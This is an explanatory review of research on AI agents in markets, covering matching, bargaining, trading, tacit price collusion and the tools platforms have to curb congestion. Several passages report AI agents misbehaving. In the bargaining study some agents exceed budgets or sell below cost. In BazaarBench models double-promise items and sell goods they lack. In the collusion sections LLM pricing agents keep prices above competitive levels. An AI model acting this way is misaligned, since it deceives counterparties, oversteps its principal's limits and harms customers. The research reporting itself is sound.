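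At first, customers got better matches when they described what they wanted in their own words for a language model to interpret than when they filled in a standard form. Most of the improvement came from interpreting messy text, not from asking follow-up questions. With better information about customers, a platform that proposed matches could do better than letting customers search for themselves, if each contact took enough effort.

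Once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. The simulated contractors answered far fewer requests in total, not just a smaller share of them. A contractor who had received 100 requests and answered 48 would now receive 500 and answer 10. If the contractor had kept answering 48, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10%.

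Much of this collapse follows from the assumptions that every agent sends its own messages and that every reply uses up some of a contractor's limited computing power. Congestion is then inevitable once enough customers have agents, as in the earlier example of 100 applicants who all apply everywhere. The 88% figure depends on how much capacity the contractors have, and real contractors could buy more. The finding about messy text is better evidence about AI because it depends on what an actual language model could do, although the paper notes that it may be specific to the prompts used.

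Adding prices recovered most of the lost welfare. A price lets an agent show how much its principal wants a match, and it can also reduce the number of messages needed. If each of 100 customers talks to each of 100 contractors, they hold 10,000 conversations, but if each person sends one offer to a central exchange, the exchange handles 200 messages. The welfare result assumes that a customer who offers more money wants the match more, but that customer may just be richer.

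### Two meetings against endless copies

Agents that search for a partner or an employee also have to represent their principals accurately. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a platform where AI copies of people meet in their place. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension per personality trait, and people who are closer together suit each other better. A copy is the same point with a random error in every trait. The searcher can either meet a few people and choose the closest, or let the platform find the person whose copy is closest to the searcher's own copy.

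Suppose people differ in a single trait, with the searcher at 0 and everyone else spread evenly between −1 and 1. After the searcher meets m people, the expected distance to the closest is 1/(m + 1), which is a half for one person and a third for two. The platform can search an unlimited number of copies and find one that matches the searcher's copy exactly, but the two people may still differ because the copies contain errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected distance to the chosen person is 0.32, so three meetings do better, at 0.25. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it takes eight meetings to do better than the platform.

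Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always leads to a better match than the platform does, however many copies the platform searches. With enough traits, two meetings are sufficient. The table gives the expected distance to the chosen person when the errors are 0.3.

| Number of traits | One random person | Best of two meetings | Best of three meetings | Unlimited search among copies |
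|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The theorem supports meeting in person less strongly than it seems to, as the second row shows. With 20 traits, almost everyone is a poor match, the errors add up, and no method does much better than picking a stranger. The model also compares copies with meetings, whereas a sensible employer might use copies to draw up a shortlist and then meet the people on it. It treats all traits as equally important, but an employer may care about only three or four.

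Liang also considers a platform that has more data about some people than others. The copies of people with more data are more accurate, so the searcher is more likely to be matched with one of them, even if both groups are equally suitable. That probability approaches 100% as the number of traits grows. In hiring, this would be another disadvantage for people with little on record.

### When a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one

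Some principals will have better agents than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 was the worst.

The seller's choice of model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, or $149 on a $1,000 laptop. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points, or $26. Some agents broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget or selling below cost. Buyer agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts, although they were told to get the lowest price.

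Newer models have different weaknesses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds of offers on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. After the cost of delay, the agents captured 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. In *PrefBench* (2026), by contrast, three 2026 models acting as sellers settled in the first round almost every time and earned far less than a simple rule for making concessions. Agents can haggle too long in one setting and give in too soon in another while closing nearly every deal in both, so the share of deals completed is a poor measure of how good the deals are.

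Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents their opponents' preferences. The agents used this information in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

### A trial with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one deal, an agent bought a snowboard identical to one that the employee it represented already owned.

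Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike for $65.

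These estimates also show that an arms race can leave prices almost unchanged. If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer upgrades too, the total rise is only 23 cents, and both have paid for a better agent. Upgrading may have other benefits, since people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

People barely noticed the difference between Haiku and Opus. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on the prices it got.

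The trial was small, and the volunteers were colleagues at the company that makes both models. They exchanged goods in only one version, in which everyone had Opus, so the losses from having a weaker agent were hypothetical. People might have looked harder at the prices if they'd had to hand over their goods for what Haiku negotiated, such as $38 for a bike.

### Stuck on one-cent improvements

Bargaining experiments show who gets the better price, but not whether AI agents make the trades they should across a whole market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange. It uses AI agents to repeat an experiment on human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962.

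The market has eleven buyers, each with a private maximum price, and eleven sellers, each with a private minimum. Both sets of limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2, six buyers and six sellers can trade, and their gains add up to $7.50, the most this market can produce. No trader knows the others' limits, but Smith's human traders were still trading close to $2 within five rounds.

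The AI agents did worse than people. By the fifth round, trading prices typically differed from $2 by 3.5% for people and by 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, which came closest of the three models. It was also the only model that clearly improved with practice.

| Model | Share of possible gains, first round | Share of possible gains, fifth round | Lowest share in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 79% |
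| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent. This looks sensible for each agent, because one cent is enough to make its offer the best and lets it keep nearly all the profit. But if the best bid is $1.50 and the lowest asking price is $2.50, closing the gap takes about 100 such steps. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, so many rounds ended before agents that could have gained from a trade had made one.

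Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit on turns would probably have allowed more trades, but a slow market also wastes time. The human figures come from a single old experiment, and the researchers didn't set out to test whether smaller models trade better in general. Still, the results weaken the common inference that a price above the competitive level proves tacit collusion, because these agents may miss that level even when they are all trying to outdo each other.

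### When honest advice backfires

Even an agent that ranks products perfectly can leave people worse off, because sellers and shoppers respond to it. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) analyse a market with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. A platform sells two of them and earns a commission on each sale. The third is available elsewhere, but shoppers find it only with AI. The AI either recommends the best two products for each shopper or chooses the best one itself.

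In the model, shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs by the larger proportion between the products they see. Suppose a shopper values the best headphones at $100, a middling pair at $60 and a basic pair at $20. The platform sells the best pair for $44 and the basic pair for $6. The prices differ by a larger proportion than the quality, so price stands out and the shopper counts quality at, say, half its true value. The best pair then seems to offer a gain of $50 − $44 = $6, and the basic pair $10 − $6 = $4. The shopper buys the best pair, for a true gain of $100 − $44 = $56.

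Now an AI assistant finds the middling pair elsewhere for $16, and the seller of the best pair cuts its price to $40. The assistant correctly ranks the best pair first and the middling pair second, and shows the shopper both. Price still stands out to the shopper, so the best pair seems to offer a gain of $10 and the middling pair $14. The shopper switches to the middling pair. The true gain falls by $12 to $44, even though the best pair was on the list and had become cheaper. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox.

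If the AI chooses instead, it picks the best pair and the paradox disappears. But shoppers who give too little attention to quality force sellers to keep prices low. An AI that counts quality in full lets sellers charge more for it, so some shoppers can end up paying more for the same product.

Who gains overall depends on which products the platform sells.

| The platform sells | AI recommends two products | AI chooses one product |
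|---|---|---|
| High and low quality | Consumers gain overall and the platform loses | Both can gain, both can lose, or only one gains |
| High and middle quality | Both can gain, or only one gains | Only one gains, or both lose |

When the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, a recommending assistant brings in a cheap competitor. If the middle-quality seller competes for budget shoppers, prices fall, consumers gain and the platform loses. But giving up on those shoppers can bring in more revenue. Suppose 100 shoppers would pay $60 for the middle-quality headphones and another 30 would pay only $40. Charging $60 brings in $6,000, while cutting the price to $40 to reach everyone brings in $5,200. If the seller gives up on budget shoppers, both of the platform's products become more expensive and the platform earns more. Consumers as a group may lose, though they can still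 gain if enough of them move up to the best product or buy something for the first time.

When AI is available, no other arrangement earns the platform more than letting the AI choose and selling the high- and middle-quality products, wherever the model allows a comparison. Yet this can leave both the platform and consumers worse off than the arrangement the platform would choose without AI. The model uses no data, and it assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper cares about quality and never favours the platform's own products, as real platforms are tempted to do.

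### What simulations leave out

None of the agents in Microsoft's market learned from one purchase to the next. A restaurant that lost customers by answering slowly couldn't buy a faster system, and a customer's agent that kept buying bad meals couldn't learn to wait. An arms race consists of such responses, so the experiment can't show where a race would lead, though it does show what might start one.

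Simulated sellers may also lack the motives that researchers assign to them. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulated market in which rules for agents seemed to protect consumers very well. But much of the benefit depended on details of the agents' setup, and changing the sellers' incentives didn't change their profits in a consistent direction. In tests with scripted sellers, the rules raised welfare only when sellers had a particular way of destroying it. Otherwise, the rules could reduce welfare or just move it between groups.

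Some newer simulations include reputation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), agents remember earlier rounds, and buyers discover a product's true quality only after paying. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents trade with and rate one another for 30 simulated days. They then put each of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week, under different instructions.

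Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. When they were instructed to exploit other traders, the share of their agreed sales that went through even though the item was missing or its condition was exaggerated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average earnings for the week rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling items the agents never had.

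The money was imaginary, so no buyer complained to a bank or sued. The dishonest agents also began with trading histories from the first 30 days and had only a week to exploit them. A seller with a good reputation can profit from a week of lying, but the experiment was too short to show whether lying would still be profitable after several months of bad ratings.

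## Could the agents collude instead of competing?

Two sellers' agents can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or having any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. From outside, it can look as if an arms race has ended, because the sellers have stopped undercutting each other, but their customers pay more than they would under competition.

### How rivals punish a price cut

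Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. When both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a day. If one cuts its price alone, it takes many of the other's customers and earns $1,500 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns $600 a day. Suppose also that after a cut, both stations charge the low price for two days and then return to the high one. A station that cuts its price earns $1,500 + $600 + $600 = $2,700 over three days, but would have earned $3,000 by keeping its price high. The owners can keep prices high without speaking to each other, because each can read the other's sign.

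Software can make this threat work faster. If the other station's program checks prices every hour, a price cut brings in only an hour's worth of extra customers, so a price war of a few hours is enough to deter the cut.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn such behaviour by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation was defined by both firms' last prices, so each program kept 3,375 scores. The program starts by choosing prices at random. After each round, it moves the old score slightly towards the profit it just made plus 95% of the best score available in the new situation. A price cut that raises profit today but starts a price war therefore ends up with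 a low score.

If each unit costs $1, competing firms in this simulated market would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The two programs' average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging $1.78 and one cut to $1.66, the other responded with about $1.54, and the first dropped further to about $1.58. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and the cut cost the first program about 3% of its long-run profit. This looks like punishment, because programs that were just drifting back to their usual prices wouldn't have gone below $1.66 first. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price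 cut, stayed close to the competitive level.

### Language models skip the training

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down in a typical setting, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour, although their prices began to rise much earlier. Language models don't need this practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in nearly the same simulated market for only 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program.

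One version of the instructions told the agent not to undermine profitability. Another told it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices in the last 50 rounds averaged about $1.69 with the second version and were higher with the first, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version in February 2026, the price averaged $1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

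The GPT-4 agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and some of the plans mentioned avoiding a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

The agents overestimated the risk of price wars. When one agent's price fell by 10 cents, the other's next price fell by only about 1 cent under the first version and 0.2 cents under the second. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' programs responded to a 12-cent cut with a 24-cent cut. When Fish and colleagues paired one agent from each version, the agent reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival.

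Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices are collusive only if rewards and punishments support them. Otherwise, sellers may just be missing a chance to earn more, like the agents in the double auction that kept improving their offers by one cent. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, to include any price above the competitive level that learning programs reach without anyone designing them to. Customers pay too much whether the high prices come from collusion or from a mistake, but a mistake lasts only until some seller gets a better agent.

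### Petrol, shares and advertisements

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local duopoly (a market with two sellers) adopted pricing software. We would expect this if each program had learned to respond to the other's price cuts. But firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so we can't tell from higher margins alone whether the programs were punishing each other.

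In securities trading, colluding means trading less. Suppose two funds know that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, the price rises quickly and their profit disappears. If both buy a little at a time, the price stays low for longer, and they make more money at the expense of the investors who sell to them. Fish and colleagues report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) showed that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. These programs profit by holding back, unlike programs racing to trade on out-of-date offers, which profit by being fastest. As a result, prices may take longer to reflect what the funds know.

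Advertisers' agents could hold back in the same way. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid, as in Google's advertising auctions. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often came close, each keeping a profit of 0.6% of the value. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5% each, so a website selling a $1 advertising slot to them would have received about 77 cents.

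Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same weakness

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a market in which the parties that harm customers don't compete with each other. The market has six sellers of different quality, a platform and one AI shopping agent. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments. It can also award badges and place decoy products. Sellers decide how much to pay for a good position and how hard to optimise their descriptions for the agent. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning to choose their strategies over 20,000 rounds.

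The shopping agent is a fixed formula that weighs quality and price but also favours products with a high position, a badge or a manipulative description. Affonso measures consumers' gain as the quality of what they get minus the price. Compared with a market where the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates, consumers gained 27.0% less when only the platform learned, 37.1% less when both the platform and the sellers learned, and 9.6% more when only the sellers learned.

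In that last case, better sellers earned more on each sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so sellers' tricks helped consumers by steering the agent towards good products. When the platform ranks by payment, a seller of poor products can buy the top position, where a manipulative description works best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6% under this ranking.

In Affonso's simulation, sellers' learning helped consumers even when payment counted for 67% of the ranking, but reduced consumers' gain by 69% when payment alone determined it. Affonso describes the platform's choice as a switch, but the simulation didn't test any values between 67% and 100%, so the harm might start well below 100%. The formula also reflects biases measured in models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer test with hotels suggests that more capable models are less influenced by position.

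This is collusion only in a loose sense, because neither side rewards or punishes the other. Each would exploit the shopping agent whatever the other did. The harm disappeared when Affonso removed the shopping agent's biases, so better shopping agents should help, though better pricing agents might only get better at colluding.

### Reasons for doubt

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning is a poor model of a real threat of collusion. It learns to collude too slowly to be useful to a firm. It also requires competitors to start at the same time with the same algorithm and settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. They suggest that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate so closely.

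The complaint about speed mostly doesn't apply to language models. They also collude under less uniform conditions. In Fish and colleagues' test, two agents with different instructions still kept prices above the competitive level. But a single sentence in the instructions changed prices a lot, so results from one simulated market may not carry over to a real one with changing costs and dozens of products.

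High prices also attract new sellers, and collusion is harder with more of them. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs achieved 85% of the possible gain from collusion with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

### One seller who won't play along

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies markets where some sellers set prices by hand and others use AI agents. In its model, the seller with the lowest price makes every sale, and prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1. The AI agents start in an equilibrium. Each person pricing by hand uses a simple method that, over time, earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rivals.

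If ten agents all charge 1, each earns 0.1 per round on average. If one seller went back to pricing by hand and the other nine agents kept their prices high, that seller could undercut them and earn far more than 0.1, so the original arrangement wouldn't have been an equilibrium. The agents must therefore be set to lower their prices if a seller switches. Collina and colleagues prove that with N sellers, the average price after the switch is at most about (ln N + 1)/N, provided the seller who switched was earning no more than the median. That is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. If M sellers price by hand, the limit is about M/e^(M−1), or 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, however many agents there are.

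This protects customers less than it seems to. The person who starts the price war earns essentially no more than an agent would have, so they have little reason to keep pricing by hand. With two sellers, the first formula gives 0.85, which is barely a limit. If the agents can adapt to a seller who stops using one, they can keep prices high in a market of any size.

### Stable but not competitive

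Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that AI agents can settle close to an equilibrium without special training. The agents must start by assigning some probability to their rivals' true strategies, learn from those rivals' past behaviour, and respond well to what they expect those rivals to do next.

Repeated games have many equilibria, and some are collusive. In one of Kang's test games, two firms choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. Running a promotion in every round is an equilibrium for both. Taking turns running promotions is also an equilibrium if a firm that breaks the pattern faces two rounds of price war. Customers would still see a promotion in every round and might mistake this for lively competition.

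Kang tested agents running on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Agents that inferred the other's strategy and planned ahead were taking turns perfectly by the end of all 20 runs, while those that only predicted the next move never did. The instructions had described turn-taking and told agents to expect it, so the test shows that agents can maintain a collusive arrangement but not that they would find one on their own.

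### What the law covers

Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, as Calvano and colleagues note. Firms that use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement are still running a cartel, but firms whose programs separately learn to keep prices high are much harder to prosecute. Affonso's case fits the law even less well, because a platform and its sellers don't compete with each other.

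Officials have warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad of the U.S. Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Asking a model whether it would cause collusion isn't much use. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### Telling peace from collusion

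Whether less competition between agents is good depends on whether they were wasting effort or giving the other side of the market a better deal. In Tullock's raffle, rivals who all spend less save money at nobody else's expense. If job seekers' agents all sent ten applications instead of a hundred, employers would benefit too. But when sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, the extra profit comes from customers. Similarly, if employers' agents set wages and stopped outbidding each other, they would hold down pay.

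Stable prices can have several causes, and the best way to tell them apart is to see what happens when one seller cuts its price.

| Why prices are stable | What happens to a seller that cuts its price |
|---|---|
| Competition has already brought them down | It earns less, even if nobody responds |
| The agents are missing a chance to earn more | It earns more, even after its rivals respond |
| The agents are colluding | It earns more at first, then loses more than it gained in a short price war, after which prices go back up |

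An investigator with access to the programs can force a price cut in a simulation, as Calvano and colleagues did. Without access, the investigator has to wait for a cut unrelated to the rivals' behaviour, such as one caused by a software fault or a clearance sale. Changes in demand offer another clue, because undercutting is more tempting when there are more customers to win. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that Q-learning programs account for this and reproduce the price cycles that collusion theory predicts.

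## What can a platform do to slow or end the race?

A platform can stop a race by changing the rules agents compete under, though agents might also stop one themselves by colluding. Batch auctions and lotteries stop races to be first. Races to win attention or a good opinion are harder to stop, because rules that obstruct a job seeker's agent can easily obstruct the job seeker too.

### Charging for each message

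Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email. The puzzle takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. In the version that Abadi describes in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions*, senders skip the puzzle if the recipient has already agreed to hear from them. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day to strangers, but a person who writes twenty would hardly notice the delay.

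Spammers can steal computer time, though. The 1.7 million infected machines behind the 3ve advertising fraud could have sent almost 15 billion messages a day, even with that much computation required for each message. Honest people with old computers would also wait longer than people with new ones. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* describes a puzzle that reduces this unfairness because the time needed to solve it depends mainly on the speed of a computer's memory. An old set-top box took only about four times as long to solve it as a workstation whose processor ran at 13 times the speed.

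Computer time is also too cheap to discourage job applications. If renting a processor costs five cents an hour, requiring ten seconds of computing per message costs the sender about 0.014 cents. That would stop a spammer who earns $30 from every million messages, or 0.003 cents each. But an application with a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 gain is worth $1, so it would take 20 hours of computing to make it unprofitable.

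A platform can charge money instead. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 more to each applicant than their next-best option. Fifty strong applicants each have a 1% chance of getting it, and 500 weak ones each have a 0.1% chance. An application is worth $10 to a strong applicant and $1 to a weak one. If applying through an AI agent costs a cent, all 550 people apply. A $2 fee keeps the weak applicants away, and the employer has only 50 applications to read. Each strong applicant's chance doubles to 2%, which is worth $20, so they are better off even after paying. A weak applicant who came back would have a chance of just under 0.2%, worth just under $2, so the fee is just high enough to keep them out.

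One objection to application fees is that they are unfair to people with little money. At $2 each, a hundred applications would cost $200, which someone with a good job can spare more easily than someone without one. The fee could also keep strong applicants away from badly paid jobs. If a job is worth only $100 more to an applicant than the next-best option, a 1% chance of getting it is worth $1, which is less than the fee.

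To avoid this, a platform could give everyone the same number of tokens, perhaps 20 a month, that nobody can buy or sell. Applicants would then weigh each job against other jobs, not against other things they need to buy. Tokens discourage hopeless applications less than fees do, because people have nothing else to spend them on. But a weak applicant would apply to 20 employers a month instead of 2,000.

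Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, requires workers to spend tokens called Connects to apply for jobs, but it also sells them. Workers can bid extra Connects for a place near the top of a client's list of applicants. Selling Connects brings back the advantage for workers with more money, and the bidding starts another contest for attention, with Upwork collecting what workers spend.

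A platform can charge a fee for each message and refund it if the recipient replies, so that people whose messages are welcome pay nothing. LinkedIn charges recruiters a credit to message a stranger and returns it if the stranger answers within 90 days. Even a polite refusal counts, so recruiters have a reason to write messages that are easy to answer. If a platform charged applicants this way and let employers keep the unrefunded fees, some employers would advertise jobs that don't exist to collect them.

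Shahidi and colleagues expect some social media platforms to charge for each post. They also describe "pay-per-crawl", a feature from Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites. The feature lets a website charge automated visitors for the pages they read, much as a pollution tax charges factories for their smoke. At a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that reads 200 hotel pages costs its user 20 cents, while a program that checks one price every second costs $86.40 a day. An agent can avoid the charge by passing for a person, so fees for reading pages, unlike fees for applications, depend on detecting agents.

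### Limiting applications

A platform can slow the race without charging fees by limiting how many applications each applicant can send. In the earlier example of 100 applicants and 100 employers, where each employer reads ten applications, a cap of ten per applicant would let employers go back to reading every application they receive.

The cap can be too tight, though. If applicants choose employers at random and may apply to only one, about 37 of the 100 employers receive no applications. That number falls to about 13 with two applications each, and to almost zero with ten.

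In Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria's model, congestion hurts applicants when jobs are scarce, because they send many applications that nobody reads. When jobs are plentiful and applying takes little effort, it hurts employers, who waste time evaluating people who have already accepted another job. Limiting applications can help in both cases. In the second case, employers would also benefit if the platform removed people from the list once they had found work.

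Some platforms limit the number of applications each job can receive. In the field experiment by Horton, Vasserman and Watt, a soft cap of this kind did no visible harm to hiring. But if a job closes after 50 applications, a job seeker whose agent applies within seconds has a large advantage over one who reads the advertisement first. The cap would then reduce congestion but start a race to apply first. The platform could avoid this by collecting applications until a deadline and drawing 50 at random.

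Caps on applicants have a different weakness because one person can open several accounts. Suppose ten of the 100 applicants open ten accounts each. The applicants now send 1,900 applications in total, and employers still read 1,000. An honest applicant has about five applications read instead of ten, while a cheat has about 53 read. Honest applicants would be even worse off with no cap and everyone else applying everywhere, but they now have good reason to cheat too.

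### Limiting claims of interest

A platform can allow unlimited applications but cap the number of employers an applicant can tell "I especially want this job", as the job markets for economists and medical residents do. Dani and colleagues note that a few medical specialties now divide these signals into gold and silver, so applicants can show which programmes they want most.

Suppose two hospitals can each make one offer, and both consider Ana and Ben equally good. If the hospitals choose at random, half the time they choose the same person and one job stays empty, so on average they fill 1.5 jobs. Now suppose Ana and Ben each send one signal to their favourite hospital. Half the time they have different favourites, and both hospitals fill their jobs by choosing the person who signalled. The other half of the time, both signal to the same hospital and the hospitals choose at random again,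 so the overall average rises to 1.75 jobs.

Coles, Kushnir and Niederle proved a more general version of this in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets*. Letting each worker send one signal raises the number of matches and makes workers better off on average, but employers may gain or lose. Signals help most when there are about as many workers as jobs. They can't help an employer judge ability, since a poor surgeon may be as keen on the job as a good one.

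AI agents can help applicants decide where to send their signals, which favours those whose agents know which employers are realistic. If orthopaedic programmes mostly interview people who signalled, an applicant with 30 signals has little reason to send a thirty-first application. The number of signals then acts as a cap on applications, and an applicant who misjudges where they have a chance loses a year.

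### Matching everyone at once

The clearinghouse that hospitals adopted in the 1950s goes further, because applicants don't have to chase offers at all. The best-known clearinghouse procedure is deferred acceptance. Each applicant gives the computer a ranked list of employers, and each employer ranks the applicants. The computer proposes each applicant to their first choice. An employer with one job provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who are then proposed to their next choices. If an applicant it prefers is proposed later, the employer drops the one it was keeping. The process ends when every applicant either has a place or has been rejected by every employer on their list.

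Applicants gain nothing under this procedure by applying early, sending more messages, or lying about which employers they prefer. The main obstacle is the effort of ranking dozens of employers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do much of this work by talking to people about what they want, so that job sites and dating apps could use procedures that only a few markets use now.

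Platforms have some reason to be cautious about intervening. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a simulated job market by Liu, Shang and Jin in which well-meant interventions could make agents' results worse. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares deferred acceptance and four other procedures with markets where AI agents negotiate freely. Such tests matter because an agent that misunderstands its principal will submit the wrong ranking, and the procedure will then use that ranking to match the principal.

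Most jobs also open at different times of year. A platform could run a match every week, but an employer who needs a plumber this afternoon won't wait. Applicants would also still want to look better than they are, because employers' rankings depend on what they believe about each applicant.

### Proving who is there

Tests such as the distorted letters on ticket sites are no longer very useful, because AI can now match people at most tasks that fit on a web page. Harder puzzles mostly hinder people, especially those with poor eyesight. The tests also can't distinguish honest use of agents from abuse. A job site that blocks all software would turn away an applicant whose agent applies to three well-chosen jobs as well as one whose agent applies to 3,000.

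To enforce many rules, the platform only needs to know that each person has one account. A login doesn't prove this. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone can log in, have an agent send spam, and open a new account after the platform bans the old one. They describe a system by the World Foundation that scans people's irises to check that each person registers only once. Such proof of personhood would make caps, equal token budgets and lotteries much harder to cheat.

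Checking identities when accounts are opened wouldn't stop people from lending theirs. A reseller who makes $400 from an account that buys four concert tickets could pay someone $50 to open it and still keep $350. To stop this, the ticket seller would have to check the same identity again at the door. Borrowed identities are less useful to a job seeker, who eventually has to turn up for work under their own name.

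People can replace a stolen password but not an iris. A single identity for every website would also let companies connect a person's job applications with their dating profile. A better system would give each site a different code for the same person, so the site could recognise a second account without learning what the person does elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues think proof of personhood can protect privacy, but only mass adoption would make it really useful. Until then, a platform that required it would turn away most of its customers.

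Signed identification verifies the agent instead of the person. The company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret digital key. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, so a spammer can't get in just by copying the company's name. If one company's agents flood the site, the site can slow them down without affecting everyone else's, which gives the company a reason to keep its agents under control.

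But a dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned and pretend to be a person. Signing will spread only if it benefits honest agents, such as through faster access or fewer tests. The ads.txt registry spread quickly because it helped the publishers who had to set it up. If websites use signatures mainly to decide whom to block, the agents that identify themselves will be the first to lose access.

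Signatures can also reveal too much. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask employers about maternity leave without revealing whom it represents. This is impossible if every message carries that person's name. The platform could instead verify the name and pass it to the employer only when the person applies.

### Outside agents or the platform's own

A platform that can't control outside agents may prefer to supply its own. Shahidi and colleagues argue that letting users bring their own agents could start an arms race that drives users away. If everyone uses the platform's agent, they argue, nobody has to worry about facing a faster or more capable one. In Anthropic's trial, for example, a stronger model barely changed prices when both sides had it.

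If a platform gives every user the same agent, it has to pay for the computing and may be liable for the agent's mistakes. Users also have to trust an agent that works for the platform. A shopper who tells a supermarket's agent to spend up to $200 has told the supermarket too, and the agent may suggest the brands that earn the supermarket the most. An outside agent can also look for a better price at another shop. A shared agent is therefore more attractive when users compete mainly with each other than when they bargain with the platform.

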